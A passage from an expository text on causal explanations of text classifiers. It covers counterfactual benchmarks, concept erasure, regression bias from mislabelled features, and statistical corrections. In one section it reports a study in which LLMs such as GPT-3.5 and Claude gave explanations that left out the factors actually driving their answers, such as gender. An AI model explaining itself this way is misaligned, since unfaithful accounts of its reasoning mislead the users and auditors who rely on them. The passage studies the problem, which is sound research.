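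Matching uses existing comments instead of writing new ones. For each angry comment, a program finds calm comments that are otherwise similar and compares the model's outputs. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, tried both human edits and existing texts with the required combination of labels. The program uses inferred features to identify calm comments, and often to find similar ones. A wrong anger label can make it compare two angry comments, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero. A wrong label for another feature can make anger appear to have an effect when it has none. If a swear word adds 0.5 to the score, and the program misses swear words in 10% of the angry comments but none of the calm ones, anger will appear to add 0.05.

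Erasure changes the model's internal representation instead of the text. In the simplest version, a linear classifier learns to recognise the feature from the representation $h$, which gives a direction $v$, and the program removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

Erasing a feature from the model's hidden representation $h$ gives a new representation $h'$, and the estimated effect of the feature is the difference between the model's outputs for $h'$ and $h$. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the feature, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer predict the feature. The newer LEACE removes all linearly encoded information about the feature in one step, with as little distortion as possible. Erasure suits features that can be absent, such as a symptom, but it can't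 change one value into another, such as "male" into "female".

The classifier learns the direction from the labels. If they come from a word list that counts "killed" as anger, erasing "anger" will also erase some of the information about war. Even with perfect labels, the direction can include correlated features. Three quarters of the angry comments in the table contain a swear word, so the direction for anger would probably include swearing. Erasing that direction would change the classifier's outputs even though anger has no direct effect.

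Zhao and colleagues search the model's representation for concepts whose removal changes the output as much as possible. They rebuild the representation from ten concepts and measure how often the model still makes its original prediction. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model classifying news, removing a concept changed this rate by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 3 for an earlier method. But the earlier method's reconstruction gave the original prediction only 17% of the time even before any concept was removed, so removing one could not lower the rate by much.

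### Restaurant reviews edited by people

To find out which method works, researchers need to know the feature's actual effect on the model's output. To measure this for *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing the opinion on food, service, ambiance or noise to positive, negative or not mentioned. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text, and in 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one.

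Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict the star rating and measured how its predictions changed within each pair. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's rating by 1.90 stars on average and people's ratings by 1.84. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98. They describe these effects as well aligned, but service seems to affect BERT's ratings almost 50% more than people's.

They then tested six explanation methods, including INLP, a comparison of group averages and a regression surrogate. None clearly beat a simple form of matching, which picks a review whose predicted labels equal those of the desired counterfactual. INLP did as well as matching at estimating the direction of the effects, but not their size.

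*MCCE* (2024) still describes CEBaB as the only known dataset with human-verified counterfactual texts. The paper tests how estimates worsen when an analyst leaves out one or two of CEBaB's four aspects. Gat and colleagues reported excellent results for LLM-written counterfactuals, which beat matching on CEBaB. But CEBaB's reviews are short, and its four aspects don't influence each other.

### Explicit causal graphs: LIBERTy

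In January 2026, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with a known process for generating texts. They wrote down a causal graph, which specifies the features that influence each other, and an equation for every feature. In the dataset of job applications, for example, the equation for education is

$$E = \mathrm{round}\big(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon\big)$$

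with results below 0 or above 3 moved to the nearest limit. $R$, $A$ and $G$ are numerical codes for race, age group and gender, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise that stands for everything else about the person. The values of $E$ run from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate).

Suppose an applicant is a Black woman in the middle age group ($R = 0$, $A = 1$, $G = 0$) and her noise value is 0.8. The sum is 1.2, so she has a bachelor's degree ($E = 1$). To generate the counterfactual, the program keeps the noise value, changes $G$ to 1 (a man) and recomputes everything that depends on $G$. The sum is now 1.6, so the man has a master's degree. His degree can also affect his work experience and certificates, so the comparison measures the total effect of gender. GPT-4o writes both texts from the feature values, using the same template and the same invented personal details. It runs at a temperature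 of zero, which removes the random choice of words.

There are three datasets:

| Dataset | Text | Output to predict | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post in a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | Three levels of suitability | 998 |

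The graph for workplace violence follows an earlier study of nurses in Minnesota. In disease detection, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom does not change the true disease. The texts average between 310 and 350 words.

Toker and colleagues explained five models, all of which are now old. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without training them.

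The explanations get two scores, error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance averages three measures of how far an estimated effect is from the reference effect, covering its direction, its size and both together. Order-faithfulness measures whether the explanation ranks the effects of two changes correctly. If a master's degree raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.30 and volunteering raises it by 0.10, an explanation that estimates 0.9 and 0.2 has the right order, although both estimates are too high.

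| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on embeddings from a model trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of all features | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted feature labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on embeddings from an untrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
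| Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasure with LEACE (three models, disease detection only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

("Untrained" here means that DeBERTa had its general training but none for the task.)

The best method works much better for some models than for others. Its error distance is 0.16 for DeBERTa, which has the same architecture as the model that supplies the embeddings, but 0.48 for GPT-4o. Matching on predicted probabilities does almost as well for GPT-4o (0.52), so training a special matching model helps little in explaining a large language model.

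The matching methods that compare features depend on classifiers that Toker and colleagues trained on 500 texts per dataset. These classifiers were 90% to 96% accurate. A disease post has seven symptoms, so if the errors were independent, an accuracy of 90.1% would mean that all seven were correct for only 48% of the posts.

A related test ranks whole features by their average effect. Matching on task-trained embeddings did best again. But for GPT-4o's judgements of CVs, work experience, education and race had the largest effects, and this method's top three included age instead of race, so an auditor who looked only at those three would have missed the effect of race.

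### Why the ranking of methods reversed

LLM-written counterfactuals did better than matching on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues think CEBaB favoured the LLM-written counterfactuals because people and language models edit text in similar ways, whereas edits on LIBERTy have to reflect the process that generated the data. For example, Gemini had no information showing that changing an applicant's gender to male should sometimes also raise the applicant's degree.

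This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's counterfactuals did worst on disease detection, where most symptoms don't affect any other feature. Another cause may be that Gemini edits an existing text, while GPT-4o writes the reference text from scratch and changes many other words. Ties could also lower the order scores. If neither of two edits changes the model's answer, their estimated effects are equal and can't be ranked. This might be why Gemini's order-faithfulness for Llama-3.1 on disease detection was only 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

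The choice of prompt mattered less. Toker and colleagues chose one that names the mediators and tells Gemini to keep the confounders fixed, and they call it the best of four. In their results, however, a prompt that lists all the features had a slightly lower error distance (0.54 against 0.57), though it would still have done worse than matching.

Another objection is that the texts are synthetic. Toker and colleagues reply that an explanation only has to describe the model it explains, so the causal graph needn't be true of the world. They also expect more and more real text to come from language models. Thirteen annotators rated the fluency of the texts at 4.85 out of 5 and the plausibility of the pairs at 4.44, and found 94% of the intended feature values in the texts (85% for CVs).

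The reply justifies using the reference effects, but the ranking of methods may not carry over to ordinary text. GPT-4o was instructed to mention every feature explicitly, so one applicant introduces herself as "a 41-year-old Black/African American woman". Few real applicants write like this, so inferred features would be less accurate on real CVs and matching would work less well. Matching also benefits from having similar texts by the same generator, which an analyst of real data may not have.

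### Sensitivity to demographic changes

The pairs can also show how strongly a model reacts to a feature. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all classes, so the maximum is 2, and compare the result with the feature's effect in the causal model:

| Feature | Effect in the causal model | Qwen-2.5 (trained) | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
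| Violence: gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Violence: age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Violence: department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| CV: race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CV: gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| CV: age | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| CV: education | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

They conclude that proprietary language models react less to demographic features, probably because their developers trained them to. The evidence for this is thin, since GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study and it reacted to race in the violence dataset more strongly than any other model did. Llama-3.1 reacted weakly to everything in that dataset, including the nurse's department. Neither model was trained on the generated data, so neither could have learned the invented effects. The low figures for gender and age are consistent with deliberate training against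 bias, but comparing a model before and after such training would be a much better test.

### Comparing an LLM's stated reasons with its behaviour

A large language model can also explain its own answer, which takes almost no extra effort. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether the concepts in such explanations are the ones that affect the answers. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the woman, now the other applicant, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

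Their method has four steps:

1. An auxiliary language model (GPT-4o) lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept is missing or has another value.
2. The tested model answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
3. The concept effect, $CE$, measures how much the distribution of answers changes. The explanation-implied effect, $EE$, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, according to the auxiliary model.
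4. Faithfulness is the correlation between $CE$ and $EE$ across the concepts in a question.

For $k$ alternative versions $x'_1, \dots, x'_k$ of the question $x$, the concept effect is

$$CE = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid x'_i)\,\Vert\,P(Y \mid x)\big), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

which is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in every version. A statistical model pools information across questions, since a single question has few concepts.

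Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, all of which have since been superseded, so the individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined", and in its explanations it always cited the men's tasks (a $CE$ of 0.03) and never their wealth (0.64). Without the mention of wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model avoid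 choosing between social groups, while its explanations cite only the ambiguity of the question. In a medical question, the patient's mental status had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.

The correlation can be misleading when none of the concepts has much effect on the answer. All three concepts in the bake sale question had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answer, yet its faithfulness score was 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. The method can also miss the effects of correlated concepts. If a question mentions both a fever and a temperature of 39.5°C, removing either one may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on the fever. The auxiliary model infers all the concepts, so if it wrongly labels an explanation as mentioning gender, an unfaithful explanation will look faithful. When GPT-4o was tested, it was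 also the auxiliary model, which could hide mistakes that it makes in both roles.

### Edits that change several features at once

Even a careful edit can change more than its target. In one of LIBERTy's pairs, an applicant's background changes from low to medium socioeconomic status, but the new statement also adds claims about leading teams and increasing client engagement. A hiring model might score the new statement higher because of these achievements, not the background. If GPT-4o regularly adds achievements for wealthier applicants, averaging over many pairs won't remove this bias.

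Edits to a model's internal state can also make a text inconsistent. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which changing the represented gender turns "his own bag" into "her own bag", while the subject of the sentence remains "the boy". The next sentence begins with "She". A classifier's output could change because of this contradiction rather than the change in gender.

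An analyst can look for spillover by computing the other inferred features before and after the edit. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) includes this check in the editing process. In its toy example, an LLM rewrites a sentence about a papaya so that the texture suggests good taste ("firm"). The LLM then labels the new sentence to check that the texture has changed as intended and the colour has not. A program can discard pairs that fail, but the remaining texts may be the ones that are easy to edit, and the edit's average effect on them may differ from its average effect on the whole collection.

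The check covers only the features on the analyst's list, and the annotator's errors can make its results wrong. If the annotator rates polite text as more formal than it is, it may reject an edit that raises only politeness, because formality appears to rise too. If it fails to detect sarcasm, it will accept an edit that adds sarcasm. Using different models for the editing and the check makes it less likely that both will miss the same change.

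Even a precise edit, such as swapping one gendered word, changes a sentence's vocabulary and statistics, which may themselves affect a language model's output. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore compares the effect of the edit with the effect of harmless rewording. If changing a patient's gender alters 6% of a model's answers and a harmless rewording alters 5%, there is little evidence that gender matters. Another remedy is to make the same change in several ways and see whether the effect stays the same.

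Some features can't be changed in isolation. Making a comment longer means adding content, even if it is only padding. An author's age is harder to change, because replacing "I'm 25" with "I'm 65" leaves the slang, references and choice of topic that might come with age. Changing those too could produce many different texts, none of which is definitively what the same person would have written 40 years later. In a job application, the stated age must also fit the rest of the text, since a 25-year-old can't have 30 years of experience. An analyst can still measure the effect of a stated age or a particular set of slang words, but should describe the result in those terms rather than as the effect of the author's age.

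## How errors in the features distort the explanation, and how to correct them

When an analyst uses regression to explain a model, the outcome is the model's own output, which can be recorded exactly, such as a toxicity classifier's score for a comment. The errors are in the inferred features, which are the predictors. Errors there are worse because, in a linear regression, random errors in a predictor bias the coefficients, whereas random errors in the outcome that average out to zero make the coefficients less precise without biasing them.

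### One feature with random errors

Suppose an LLM annotator labels comments as angry or not angry, and the analyst compares the classifier's average score for the two groups. Two numbers describe the annotator's mistakes. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of comments labelled angry that really are angry, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of comments labelled not angry that really are not. In this invented sample, angry comments have an average score of 0.50 and other comments 0.30:

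| Annotator's label | Comments | Correct | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 300 | 240 (PPV 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.46 |
| Not angry | 700 | 630 (NPV 0.9) | 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.32 |

The true difference is 0.20, but the analyst finds 0.14. Each group contains some comments that belong in the other, which pulls the averages together. With $\Delta$ for the true difference, the regression slope is

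$$\Delta\,\big[\text{PPV} - (1-\text{NPV})\big] = \Delta\,(\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)$$

so here it shrinks by a factor of 0.7. Labelling another million comments would only make the wrong answer more precise. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the output, meaning that wrongly labelled comments have the same average score as other comments of their true kind.

Annotation errors multiply the measured effect of a feature by a factor that depends on how common the feature is. If an annotator correctly labels 90% of the comments that have the feature and 90% of those that don't, the factor is 0.80 when half of the comments have the feature, 0.49 when 10% do and 0.08 when 1% do. If questions and threats each raised the score by 0.20, but half of the comments contained a question and 1% a threat, the analyst would measure effects of 0.16 and 0.016 and wrongly rank questions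 far above threats.

### Credit for the wrong feature

In a linear regression with one predictor and errors unrelated to the outcome, measurement error only shrinks the estimated effect. With several predictors, it can also cause the regression to attribute one feature's effect to another. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, say that many researchers wrongly believe measurement error always makes their findings more conservative.

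Suppose a classifier's output depends on anger, with a coefficient of 1, and not at all on exclamation marks. The two features have a correlation of 0.5, and both have a variance of 1. A program counts the exclamation marks perfectly, but the anger score has a reliability of 0.6. This means that true anger accounts for 60% of the variance in the scores. The errors raise the variance of the anger score to 1/0.6, or 1.67. The fitted coefficients $b_1$ (anger) and $b_2$ (exclamation marks) have to reproduce each feature's covariance with the output:

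$$1.67\,b_1 + 0.5\,b_2 = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.5\,b_1 + b_2 = 0.5$$

The solution is $b_1 \approx 0.53$ and $b_2 \approx 0.24$. The anger score misses some of the anger, and the exclamation marks contain information about what it misses, so the regression uses them to fill the gap. For a correlation $r$ and a reliability $\lambda$, the coefficients are

$$b_1 = \frac{\lambda(1-r^2)}{1-\lambda r^2} \qquad\qquad b_2 = \frac{r(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda r^2}$$

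The false effect disappears only if anger is measured perfectly ($\lambda = 1$) or the features are uncorrelated ($r = 0$). A significance test would not reveal that the effect is false, because with 10,000 comments the 0.24 would be about seven standard errors from zero even if anger explained only a tenth of the variation in the scores.

Analysts usually rescale features to a variance of 1 before ranking them. Doing this to the anger score raises its coefficient to 0.68 and leaves the irrelevant feature's at 0.24. If the anger score's reliability were 0.25, both coefficients would be 0.40, and the irrelevant feature would seem as important as the one that drives the output. A feature's rank therefore depends partly on how well the analyst measured it. Length is especially likely to seem too important, because a program can measure it exactly and it correlates with many other features.

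Averaging repeated measurements helps if their errors are independent. Averaging three such anger ratings, each with a reliability of 0.6, would raise the reliability to 0.82 and lower the false coefficient from 0.24 to 0.11. But ratings from three prompts to the same LLM will share many errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

### Errors related to the output

Error is differential if it is related to the explained model's output even after accounting for the true features. It can bias a coefficient in any direction. If the inferred feature is $z = c + \epsilon$, the slope in a regression on that feature alone is

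$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,c) + \mathrm{Cov}(f,\epsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

The covariance of the output $f$ with the error $\epsilon$ can be negative and larger in magnitude than the positive covariance of $f$ with the true feature. The slope then has the wrong sign.

For example, suppose a list of anger words matches comments in which people name their own anger, but misses attacks on others that use none of the listed words:

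| Comments | Number | Average toxicity score | Matched by the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, such as "I'm furious about the delays" | 100 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Angry, such as "You people make me sick" | 100 | 0.60 | No |
| Calm | 800 | 0.30 | No |

Angry comments score 0.40 on average, 0.10 higher than calm ones. But the comments the list matches average 0.20 and the rest average 0.33, so anger appears to lower the score by 0.13. The list classifies about 90% of the comments correctly and never labels a calm comment as angry. If it had missed 100 angry comments at random, the analyst would have found that anger raised the score by 0.09.

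TeBlunthuis and colleagues reproduced such a reversal in a simulation. Their classifier measured a predictor with 74% accuracy, and its labels correlated only weakly (−0.17) with the part of the outcome that the true predictors didn't explain. This was enough to flip the sign of the estimated coefficient.

Differential error is probably the normal case when the explained model is a text model, because the annotator and the model process the same words. Wording that misleads the annotator may also affect the model's output, as when an LLM annotator and a toxicity classifier both misread harmless idioms. The unequal errors of demographic proxies are also differential when the output differs between the people a proxy recognises and those it misses. Purely random variation between two runs of an annotator does less harm.

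An analyst can check for this problem using a sample of gold labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest fitting a model that predicts the annotator's label from the gold label and the other features, then testing whether adding the outcome improves the prediction. In the table, all the angry comments that the list missed have higher scores than the ones it matched, so even a small sample would reveal the problem. When the relationship is weaker, an analyst may miss differential error in a sample of 100 texts.

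### Perspective as a measuring instrument

Perspective, the toxicity classifier that gave very different scores to the same statement in two dialects, provides a real example. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used it to measure a feature, so its mistakes are errors in the data rather than the behaviour to be explained. Their data contained 448,000 comments from news sites, with the number of likes for each. People had labelled the comments for toxicity and for whether they disclosed an identity, such as the writer's race or ethnicity.

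Perspective's labels matched the human labels on 92% of the comments and had an F-score of 0.79, which many researchers would consider good enough. But it wrongly labelled comments as toxic more often when they disclosed an identity. The correlation between the errors and disclosure was only 0.12.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues then ran two regressions, once with the human labels and once with Perspective's:

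- Toxicity as a predictor: they predicted identity disclosure from toxicity, likes and the interaction between them. With Perspective's labels, a researcher could wrongly conclude that likes have no direct relationship with disclosure. The number of likes contained no error, but its coefficient was wrong because the toxicity labels did.
- Toxicity as the outcome: they predicted toxicity from likes, disclosure and their interaction. Perspective's labels gave likes a small negative effect, while the human labels showed no detectable one.

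The samples were so large that even a small bias could be mistaken for a real effect. A smaller study might have missed the false effect of likes, but only because it would have missed most small effects, including real ones.

Few researchers correct for misclassification. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers and found that 85% reported a measure of accuracy such as precision or recall. Only 19% mentioned that misclassification could introduce error into the analysis, and only one study corrected for it.

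### "LLM hacking"

With an LLM annotator, the conclusion can also depend on the researcher's choice of model and prompt. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this choice leads to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as detecting humour or the political leaning of a manifesto, and generated 13 million labels using 18 language models and at least five prompts per task.

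The study used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, one hypothesis is that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The study counted a conclusion as wrong if the LLM's labels and the human labels gave different results for whether the difference was statistically significant, or for its direction.

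Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and those from the smallest models about 50%. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%.

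High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. In one task, some labels with an F-score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half of the time. Careful prompting also seemed to help little. In a regression that predicted when conclusions would be wrong, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation and the F-score for about 8%. The figure for prompts understates their importance, since a better prompt can raise the F-score. The whole regression explained only 15% of the variation. Baumann and colleagues also found that neither agreement among human annotators nor passing the Alternative Annotator Test guaranteed a correct conclusion.

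Some of the 31% comes from the strict definition of a conclusion. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and an LLM's labels give 0.04, the conclusions count as contradictory, although the evidence is almost the same. The risk of a false positive approached 70% when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05. But errors remained common far from the threshold, and Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, have since been superseded, so the rate may be lower today.

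A dishonest researcher could do much more damage by picking the model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 68% of the hypotheses where a difference existed, at least one combination reversed it. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the model and prompt before seeing the results and reporting every combination they tried.

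In this study the LLM's label was the outcome rather than a predictor, but the same arithmetic applies to the simplest kind of explanation, which has one yes-or-no predictor and a yes-or-no outcome. The logistic regression coefficient is then the logarithm of an odds ratio, which stays the same if the two variables swap places. Predicting whether a comment is angry from whether it was flagged therefore gives the same coefficient as predicting the flag from anger. The error rate could still differ when the groups come from a model's outputs, because the study formed its groups from keywords and information about the texts.

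### Correcting the coefficient with gold labels

Dividing the slope by PPV + NPV − 1, as the formula for a single feature suggests, corrects for random errors but not for differential ones. In the example with random errors, it turns 0.14 back into 0.20. In the example with the word list, it turns −0.13 into −0.15, which is further from the true value of 0.10. To correct differential error, the analyst needs to know which texts the annotator gets wrong, and this requires comparing its labels with gold labels because an accuracy report is not enough.

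The simplest correction that works for predictors is Predict-Then-Debias, which goes back to a method from 2000. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, extended it to more kinds of samples. People label a random sample of the texts, and the analyst runs the same regression three times:

$$\hat\beta = \hat b^{\,z}_{\text{rest}} + \left(\hat b^{\,c}_{\text{gold}} - \hat b^{\,z}_{\text{gold}}\right)$$

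Here $\hat b^{\,z}_{\text{rest}}$ is the coefficient from the inferred feature on the texts without gold labels. On the gold sample, $\hat b^{\,c}_{\text{gold}}$ is the coefficient from the gold labels and $\hat b^{\,z}_{\text{gold}}$ is the coefficient from the inferred feature. The difference between the two gold-sample coefficients estimates the bias.

Suppose the analyst has 10,000 comments and people label 500 of them for anger. On the other 9,500, the inferred anger labels give a coefficient of 0.14. On the 500, the human labels give 0.21 and the inferred labels give 0.15. The corrected coefficient is 0.14 + (0.21 − 0.15) = 0.20.

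The analyst doesn't have to model the annotator's mistakes to use this method. If the gold sample is random, it contains the same kinds of errors in the same proportions as the whole collection, so the method gives the right answer in large samples even if the errors are differential. If people label only short or easy comments, the difference between the two coefficients estimates the bias for those comments, not for the whole collection.

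A bad feature can make the corrected coefficient less precise than the gold labels alone, because its random errors enter the formula twice. Kluger and colleagues avoid this with a weight $\omega$:

$$\hat\beta = \hat b^{\,c}_{\text{gold}} + \omega\left(\hat b^{\,z}_{\text{rest}} - \hat b^{\,z}_{\text{gold}}\right)$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is the original formula, and with $\omega = 0$ it does not use the inferred feature. The program estimates the best $\omega$ from the data. To compute the confidence interval, it draws thousands of new samples from the data with replacement and repeats the calculation on each. If some people wrote several comments, it should draw authors instead of comments.

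Kluger and colleagues tested the method on a regression of house prices on income, night-time lights and road density, with the lights and roads inferred from satellite images. They repeatedly drew samples of 40,000 observations, 1,500 of which had accurate values for every variable. The uncorrected regression consistently overestimated the effect of night-time lights. Estimates from the 1,500 accurate observations alone were right on average, but varied so much that they were sometimes further off than the uncorrected estimates. The corrected estimates were approximately unbiased and varied less.

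### When the outcome is inferred too

If an analyst uses an LLM instead of people to judge a model's errors, or to measure the gap between its scores and people's, the outcome to be explained is inferred. Two well-known corrections address this case.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method that gave its name to a whole family of corrections in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For a linear regression, the formula is

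$$\hat\theta = \tilde X^{\dagger}\,\hat y(\tilde X) - X^{\dagger}\big(\hat y(X) - y\big)$$

where $X^{\dagger}v$ stands for the coefficients from regressing $v$ on the features $X$. The tilde marks the texts without gold labels, $\hat y$ is the inferred outcome and $y$ the gold label. Suppose the LLM's estimates of human toxicity ratings rise by 0.03 per 100 words, and in the gold sample the amount by which the LLM overestimates the ratings rises by 0.02 per 100 words. The corrected effect of length on human ratings is then 0.01 per 100 words.

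Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, corrects the outcome of each text before the regression:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

Here $\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the gold label from the LLM's label and other information, $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled text $i$ and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the analyst selected that text for labelling. Suppose people label 5% of the comments, and $\hat g$ is 0.30 for a certain kind of comment. An unlabelled comment keeps the value 0.30. A labelled one gets 0.30 + 0.70/0.05 = 14.3 if people call it toxic and 0.30 − 0.30/0.05 = −5.7 if they don't. These values make no sense individually, but they have the right average. If people would call 40% of these comments toxic, the average is 0.40.

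With a simple random sample and a linear regression, the two methods give almost the same result. Design-based supervised learning also lets the analyst sample some texts with a higher probability than others, as long as every probability is known and above zero.

Egami and colleagues tested their method with 100 gold labels on datasets of about 500 texts. The task was to estimate how common a label is, and the annotator was Flan-UL2, an open model from 2023. The table gives the typical error in percentage points:

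| Task | LLM accuracy | LLM labels only | Gold labels only | Corrected | 95% intervals from LLM labels that contain the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| Emotion | 70% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 67% |
| Toxicity | 57% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0% |

For emotion, the LLM's labels alone came closest because their errors happened to nearly cancel. But a researcher could not have known this without gold labels, and the confidence intervals were much too narrow. For toxicity, the LLM's labels were so poor that they added almost nothing to the 100 human ones.

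Neither method is a safe choice when the errors are in a predictor. Egami and colleagues list text-based predictors as outside the scope of their 2023 method. Kluger and colleagues point out that PPI++, a more efficient version of prediction-powered inference, can fail with inferred predictors because the quantity it minimises may no longer have a single lowest point. Predict-Then-Debias avoids this problem by correcting the coefficients directly, so it also works when both the outcome and some predictors are inferred.

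All of these corrections need gold labels that were not used to build the annotator. The guide *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing the same data makes the prediction errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. For the same reason, an analyst who tries several prompts should use part of the gold sample to choose one and the rest to estimate the correction. Egami and colleagues' method similarly splits the gold sample into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others.

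### Modelling the annotator's mistakes

Maximum likelihood adjustment, which TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose, describes the annotator's mistakes with an explicit statistical model. For an inferred yes-or-no predictor $z$, it uses the identity

$$P(f, z) = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}} P(f \mid c)\;P(z \mid c, f)\;P(c)$$

The factor $P(f \mid c)$ is the regression the analyst wants. $P(z \mid c, f)$ is the error model, which gives the probability of the annotator's label given the true feature and the output. $P(c)$ is how common the feature is. All three factors can also depend on other features. The program finds the coefficients that make all the data most probable. For a comment with a gold label, it uses the true value. For any other comment, it uses both possible values, weighted by their probability.

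In the word-list example, the gold labels would show that the list misses angry comments with high scores, so the program would treat an unmatched comment with a score of 0.60 as probably angry. It can do this only because the error model includes the output $f$. Omitting $f$ would mean assuming that the error is not differential.

In simulations with 100 to 400 gold labels and 1,000 to 10,000 texts, maximum likelihood adjustment was the only one of four corrections that worked for both predictors and outcomes, with random and with systematic errors. GMM calibration worked well for a predictor with random errors, but with systematic errors and few gold labels it was nearly as bad as no correction. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing gold labels many times, handled both kinds of error in a predictor but was less precise. A correction based only on summary figures such as the PPV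 and NPV failed in all four situations. Maximum likelihood adjustment also worked in the Perspective example, with 10,000 random gold labels.

The disadvantage is that the correction can fail if the error model is wrong, for example if the annotator's mistakes depend on sarcasm and the analyst leaves sarcasm out of the model. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend comparing the result with that of another method.

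| Correction | Error in a predictor | Error in the outcome | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-Then-Debias | Yes | Yes | Gold sample drawn with known probabilities |
| Maximum likelihood adjustment | Yes | Yes | Correct model of the annotator's mistakes |
| Design-based supervised learning (2023 version) | No | Yes | Gold sample drawn with known probabilities |
| Prediction-powered inference (original version) | No | Yes | Random gold sample, independent of the annotator |

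The uncorrected coefficients are better for predicting outputs from the inferred features. In the first example, the classifier's scores differ by 0.14 between comments labelled angry and comments labelled not angry, so an analyst forecasting scores from the labels should use 0.14. The corrected figure of 0.20 is the one to use for the difference between comments that are actually angry and those that are calm. The corrections don't change the labels of individual comments, so an explanation of a single score can still rest on a wrong label.

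### How many labels, and when people's labels are enough

For Predict-Then-Debias with the best weight, Kluger and colleagues derive how much the inferred feature adds. For a single coefficient and a simple random sample,

$$\frac{\text{variance with correction}}{\text{variance with gold labels only}} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\rho^2$$

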